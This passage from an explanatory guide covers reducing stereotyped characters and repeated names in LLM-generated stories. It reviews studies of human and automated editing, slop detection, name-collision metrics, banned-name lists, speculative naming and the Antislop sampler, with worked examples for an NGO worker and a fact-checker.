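| "my heart in my throat" | No | Natural | Replace with something a worried person might do |
| "A little girl took my hand and would not let go" | No | Odd | Replace with someone who knows about the water |
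| "Officials shrugged" | No | Natural | Replace with something useful from the officials |
| "I fought for her anyway" | No | Odd | Replace with the test |
| "because somebody has to, and because hope is stubborn" | No | Odd | Delete |

The swap test is poor at catching stereotyped narrative roles, so the editor should also underline what the other characters do. "Officials shrugged" passes the test, for example, even though it helps make Elara the only person who cares.

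For the fact-checker's passage, the swapped job is nurse.

| Sarah Chen's passage | Do the facts support it? | With the job swapped | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My name is Sarah Chen" | No | Natural | Keep in one story, and count it in a batch |
| "I do not do small talk" | No | Odd | Delete |
| "I adjusted my glasses" | No | Natural | Delete to save space. It would do no harm in a single story |
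| "read the post about the water again, slowly. It cited no laboratory" | Yes | Slightly odd | Keep, as job content |
| "I rang the utility, asked for the test results and compared the dates" | Yes | Slightly odd | Keep, as job content |
| "Everyone else in the newsroom had panicked. I had not" | No | Natural, in a hospital | Replace with a colleague who helps |
| "The truth is cold, precise and patient, and so am I" | No | Odd | Replace with what she found |

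These are made-up edits of the two passages. The NGO worker:

> I drove to the clinic with the test kits, after turning back once for the bottles I had left on my desk. The nurse said that everyone who had complained used the east tap. I took two samples there and one at the pump. The water office looked up its last test for me, which was in May. We'll know more tomorrow.

The fact-checker:

> My name is Sarah Chen. I read the post about the water again, slowly. It cited no laboratory. I rang the utility, asked for the test results and compared the dates. The latest test was from nine days before the first complaint. Our health reporter knew a doctor in that part of town and rang her. By six we could only say that nobody had tested the water since the complaints began.

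The forgotten bottles and the helpful reporter are invented, which is fine in fiction. If the NGO worker is a real person, an editor who needs a specific example of something she did has to ask her for one.

Professional editors also replace more than they delete. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) describes 8,035 edits that 18 writers made to 1,057 paragraphs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Replacements made up 74% of the edits, deletions 18% and insertions 8%. About 17% of the edits dealt with clichés and 18% with unnecessary explanation.

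One writer made a vague tension specific by replacing "a brief reprieve from the unsaid words that floated between them" with "time to think of what to say" and adding what the character hadn't told the others, which was that her boyfriend was black. About 30% of the edits other than deletions changed the meaning of the text, as this one did.

Editors don't need to agree on how to fix a phrase. Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, one of which had numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One writer shortened this to say that the numbers stared back, another wrote a new image, and the third deleted the phrase. Such differences are useful across a batch because different editors will change the texts in different ways.

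*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) measured the limits of editing with 81 people. They edited drafts by OpenAI's o4-mini for tasks such as wedding vows and apologies, and wrote other texts without help. Editing made the drafts more like each person's own writing, but the drafts remained closer in style to the model's text than to that person's unassisted text. They also resembled other people's edited drafts more than the editor's own writing. The participants nevertheless rated the edited drafts and their unassisted writing as equally representative of their style.

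The study measured style rather than stereotypes, but an editor who starts from Elara's diary may similarly keep more of it than she realises. When most of a passage is underlined, writing a new one from the facts is probably quicker and safer.

### Software that rewrites sentences

Researchers were automating this kind of editing before ChatGPT came out in 2022. *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues, 2019) describes a collection of about 180,000 Wikipedia sentences, each paired with an editor's more neutral version. One of the paper's two systems estimates how likely each word is to be biased, then uses those estimates to rewrite the sentence. It can change "exposed as an unprincipled politician" to "described as an unprincipled politician", which no longer implies that the accusation is true. In tests on sentences where the editor had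 changed a single word, its output matched the editor's version about 46% of the time.

About 12% of a sample of the Wikipedia edits concerned assumptions about groups of people. One original sentence said that a lead programmer usually spends "his career mired in obscurity". The editor changed it to "Lead programmers often spend their careers mired in obscurity", which removed the assumption that lead programmers are men but kept the claim that they are obscure. Someone who checks a text about NGO workers only for gender could likewise leave its other stereotypes in place.

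*PowerTransformer* (2020) changes how much control a character seems to have. It removes the verbs that signal agency, then fills the gaps using a list of verbs that suggest more or less agency. For example, it changes "Mey daydreamed about being a doctor" to "Mey pursued her dream to be a doctor". In tests on raising or lowering agency, the output had the requested level 86% of the time, but this was measured with the same verb list that guided the system's edits. Human raters also compared its output with other systems' output.

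A tool like this could turn residents who wait at a pump into residents who shut it. That improves a story, but it changes what happens, as does replacing "daydreaming" with "pursuing". In a report about a real town, the edited sentence would be false.

Large language models write more fluent edits, but it is harder to limit what they change. *Seeing Like an AI* (2024) tested several on Wikipedia's neutrality policy. The models removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia editors had removed, but also made many changes that the editors had not. Crowd workers still tended to rate the models' versions as more neutral and more fluent than the editors'. A reader's approval therefore doesn't show that a model changed only what it should have.

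Newer models have the same problem. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, each with an expert's comments, and asked for one of five kinds of revision. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the models changed the meaning significantly. For example, one student had argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude's grammar edit changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is nearly the opposite.

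The students' own revisions were smaller and varied more in direction, while the three models moved the essays in a common direction. Having a model edit 200 stories could remove a stereotype from each but make the stories more alike.

*Voice Under Revision* (Van Nuenen, 2026) found a similar shift across models when GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 300 personal stories. All three used longer words and fewer contractions and first-person pronouns, whether the prompt said "improve" or just "rewrite". The rewrites also had fewer words for events and causes, and were more abstract and retrospective. This suggests that the editing procedure above may work poorly, since it tries to replace abstractions with acts.

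Asking the models to preserve the author's voice made the changes 32% smaller on average but did not reverse them. It was better at stopping the models from adding dramatic phrases than from removing contractions. A user who asks a model to remove the stubborn hope from a diary should check whether it has also removed "I'd" and "because".

One way to limit the damage is to check each rewrite automatically. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes a system that rewrites texts to remove words for professions, among other things, so that a classifier can't rely on them. A Claude Sonnet model judges each rewrite from the original, the new version and the intended change. If the rewrite fails, Claude Opus corrects it once and Sonnet judges it again. Five further checks require that:

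- the text has changed;
- no profession word remains;
- any words that indicate gender fit the intended edit;
- the length is between 0.75 and 1.30 times the original;
- no banned substitute for the job title has appeared.

The last check stops an editor from replacing "fact-checker" with something like "verification specialist". In a similar check for stereotypes, an editor who has removed "passionate" could search for "driven" and "devoted".

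### Models are poor at finding the faults

Editors must find the phrases before they can change them. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find them. "Slop" is a popular term for low-quality, formulaic machine prose. The researchers used 19 experts' descriptions to divide it into seven faults, including irrelevance, repetitive structure, bias and unsuitable tone. Three professional copy-editors then judged news articles and short answers to questions, and highlighted the faulty passages.

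GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini received the same guide as the copy-editors. The models labelled 3% to 8% of the texts as slop, while the copy-editors labelled about a third. The models agreed with the copy-editors about as often as chance would predict (kappa between −0.01 and 0.03).

That result is weaker evidence against the models than it looks, because the copy-editors hardly agreed with one another about the overall label either, with kappas from −0.12 to 0.11. They agreed much better on which passages had something wrong with them. GPT-5 also did badly at finding those passages, which is stronger evidence against the models. Only about 14% of the text it highlighted matched what people had highlighted, and it found about 11% of what they had marked. Giving it up to five examples hardly helped. A much smaller model, Qwen 7B, reached about 30% on both measures after training for the task.

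Even when GPT-5 searched news articles for one fault at a time, it did no better than chance at picking out the articles people had marked. It found something in 80% of the articles, and people had marked 81% of those. This looked like an improvement, but people had marked 82% of all the articles. GPT-5 also still highlighted mostly different passages from the ones people had marked.

For stereotypes, this suggests that a person should mark the faults and the model should at most suggest a rewrite of one sentence, using facts that the person provides. A model that misses most of the faults will change a few phrases but still portray the character as a saint. The evidence is indirect, because formulaic prose and role stereotypes only partly overlap, and current models are more capable than GPT-5. An editor who wants to use a model to find faults could first compare its highlights with her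 own on about 20 texts.

A simple script is more reliable for faults that she can list. *MUSE* (2026), a system for writing stories in Chinese, uses scripts to find about 20 kinds of overused pattern without calling a model. The scripts skip quoted speech when they count dashes, because good novels also use many dashes in dialogue. A script that searches for "tireless" might also skip dialogue, because a character may have a motive for flattering the aid worker. *MUSE* also checks whether a revision has introduced a new overused word. In one case, a revision that reduced the use of "it" added too many uses of "they", which a further revision removed.

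### Counting repeated names

No amount of editing one story will show that its hero has the same name as forty others. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* measures this with the collision rate from the first section. If name i appears cᵢ times among N characters, then

collision rate = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

The denominator is the number of ways to draw two characters in order, and the numerator is the number of those draws in which both have the same name. Suppose that in a batch of ten characters, four are named Amina, three are named Sarah and three have unique names. The rate is (4 × 3 + 3 × 2) / (10 × 9) = 18/90 = 0.20.

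Suppose the publisher bans Amina and Sarah, and the model writes four Leilas and three Hannahs instead. The table separates repeats of names the model already overused from repeats of new names.

| | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated names | Amina (4), Sarah (3) | Leila (4), Hannah (3) |
| Collisions from known names | 0.20 | 0 |
| Collisions from new names | 0 | 0.20 |
| Collision rate | 0.20 | 0.20 |

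A search for Amina and Sarah would find neither name, although the batch is just as repetitive as before. The study calls this displacement the "balloon effect". The study counts a name as known if at least 2% of a model's characters had it before anyone tried to prevent repetition.

Opening lines need a different measure, since every story has exactly one. Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, take the share p of a model's N answers to one task that begin with the most common five words. Even if no opening repeats, p is 1/N, so they rescale it:

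score = (p − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

If four of ten fact-checker stories open with the same five words, the score is (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 0.33. The words must match exactly, so "Thanks for sending this" and "Thank you for sending this" count as different openings.

### What happened when researchers banned names

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* compares eight strategies in 20 models, with 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Each prompt supplied five pictures or words to include in the story. Besides the plain prompt and the instruction to avoid clichéd names, which failed, the strategies included:

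- a list of the model's 20 most frequent names, with an instruction not to use them;
- a reviewer, which asks for a new name when one has appeared more than three times or in over 1% of stories;
- three versions of a method that drafts several sets of names, scores them and selects one.

The table shows averages over 19 or 20 models. A name counts as registered if it appears in US records of given names. The last column compares the number of tokens per story with the number under the plain prompt.

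| Strategy | Collision rate | Part from new names | Share of the top name | Registered names, English | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 7.3% | 0.2% | 20.9% | 52% | 1.0 |
| Ban on 20 names | 1.6% | 1.4% | 7.9% | 20% | 1.3 |
| Reviewer | 1.0% | 0.8% | 5.0% | 38% | 2.8 |
| Draft, score, select (moderate) | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.4% | 44% | 3.3 |
| Draft, score, select (strict) | 0.4% | 0.4% | 2.6% | 44% | 3.3 |

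The ban used a third more tokens but cut the average collision rate by more than three quarters, so the study's conclusion that fixed lists "merely displace" repetition is too strong. Displacement does explain most of the remaining collisions, since new names caused nearly nine tenths of them. In Gemma 3 27B's text-prompted stories, for example, the most frequent name changed from Tiber, given to 68 characters, to Hemlock, given to 44.

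The ban increased repetition in only one model, Llama 3.3 70B. The model had rarely named its characters, but when given a list of forbidden names, it named 78 characters Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine, and its collision rate rose from 2.8% to 8.1%. The ban may have prompted the model to name its characters.

The ban also led models to make names up. The share of registered names fell from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German. An aid worker with an invented name like Zorvath would be less believable than one with an overused name like Elara. Lists of banned names also don't transfer well between languages, because the 50 most frequent names in each language overlapped little.

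### Draft, score and select

The best-performing method, which the researchers call speculative naming, builds on the use of verbalized sampling described earlier, in which the model proposes five sets of names for a story with placeholders. It adds a memory of the names already used:

1. A program scores every name by how common it is, either in the model's ordinary stories or in the current batch, whichever is higher. A set's score s is the sum of its names' scores.
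2. The program selects a set, favouring probable sets with low scores.
3. It fills in the placeholders and adds the chosen names to its count.

In the moderate version, a set with stated probability p gets the weight

p · exp(−λs)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty, here 10. The program then draws one set at random according to these weights. The strict version rejects any set containing a name with a score of 0.02 or more, and takes the most probable of those left. If none are left, it takes the set with the lowest score.

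Here is an invented case with one character and, to keep it short, three candidates.

| Candidate | Stated probability | Score | Chance with λ = 10 | Strict version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 50% | 0.30 | 6% | Rejected |
| Grace | 30% | 0.05 | 47% | Rejected |
| Njeri | 20% | 0.01 | 47% | Selected |

Amina is the model's most likely choice of name, but 30% of earlier characters have it, so its weight is only 0.5 × exp(−3) = 0.025, compared with about 0.18 for each of the other names.

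The strict version reduced the mean collision rate from 7.3% to 0.4%. Most of the reduction came from drafting alternatives, which lowered the rate to 0.8% without any scoring. The count mainly helps with names that keep recurring. Without it, Elara remained the most frequent name throughout one model's run of 209 stories, at 9% to 12% of characters. When the count was used, other names soon overtook Elara, and the most frequent name made up only 4% to 6% of characters.

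The 0.4% figure also depends on treating "Kaelen Voss" and "Kaelen Thorne" as different names, though readers would probably notice if many people in a batch were called Kaelen. About 40% of the names from this method were full names, compared with at most 5% from the plain prompt. When only first names are counted, the strict version's collision rate is 1.00% and the reviewer's is 1.08%, so the strict version loses almost all of its advantage over the reviewer.

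There is little sign that readers liked the stories better. Three people, one of them a researcher on the study, compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced them. They found the strict version's names more natural than the plain prompt's in six of the eight pairs where a majority chose one, but preferred the plain prompt's story for creativity in seven of ten, and either result could be due to chance.

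For a publisher with 50 stories, a spreadsheet with the reviewer's limit of three uses per name would catch most repetition. The full method isn't needed at that scale, since the program's running count only takes effect after 50 names. The strict version may also go too far, because it repeats names less often than human fiction does. In a batch of stories set in one Kenyan town, a few people should share a name.

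### From names to traits

The study presents as a hypothesis that the same steps might control traits, motives and gestures, but nobody seems to have tried this. The study applied the selection method only to names. It also measured how often sentence openings repeat, and found that an instruction to avoid clichés could make them repeat more.

A program can insert a new name into a finished story but not a trait such as a sense of humour, so traits would have to be chosen before the story is written. The model would propose five short character sketches, the program would score their traits against those already used, and the model would then write the story.

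The program would also have to treat "reserved", "curt" and "dry" as near-equivalent descriptions of a fact-checker. Otherwise a model could avoid the penalty by changing the adjective, which would be another case of displacement.

A program that penalises repetition needs to exempt the ordinary tasks of a job. Nearly every fact-checker compares sources, so penalising that detail would soon select fact-checkers who don't. The cutoff would also have to vary by trait, because there are thousands of first names but perhaps only 20 plausible reasons for joining an NGO. If a batch used all 20 equally, each would apply to 5% of characters, and a 2% limit would reject every reason.

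Finally, details tend to repeat together. Of the 20,000 stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected, 49% combined a name, an occupation and a place all from a list of 61 words. Of Claude's stories, 56% had the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Changing the name Elias would not change the lighthouse setting. It makes sense to record each story's name, motive, manner, setting and ending in separate columns, calculate a collision rate for each column, and look for rows that match in several columns.

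Varied names don't guarantee varied plots either. In the name study, stories generated without the five pictures or words were more alike with every naming method, so a batch still needs prompts with different situations.

### Changing how the model generates text

*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) describes two further options for people who run a model themselves. The first is a *sampler*, a program that controls how the model picks each token. When a banned phrase appears, the sampler returns to the phrase's first token, makes that token less probable and has the model continue from there. It acts only on the whole phrase, so banning "heart in my throat" doesn't affect other uses of "heart". At a lower strength, it also allows a banned word when the context makes that word very likely, such as "tapestry" in an essay about tapestries.

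The sampler suppressed more than 8,000 patterns without harming the writing. It needs access to the model's token probabilities, which most chatbots don't provide, and its backtracking made generation 69% to 96% slower.

The second option is to retrain the model, which requires access to its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Paech and colleagues show the model the point where a banned phrase began and train it to favour several alternatives. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for instance, the model becomes less likely to write "Elara" and more likely to write "Nadia" or "Freya". Their method removed 83% to 92% of the banned patterns in Gemma 3 12B and changed writing quality by less than 1%. A standard form of preference training removed about 80% and noticeably damaged the writing.

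Each new model has to be retrained, and retraining is also subject to displacement. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* includes a version of Gemma 3 27B with this training. With a plain prompt, its collision rate was 4.4%, compared with 9.1% for the ordinary version, but Tiber was still its most frequent name. With a list of banned names added, the retrained version named 51 characters Fitzwilliam.
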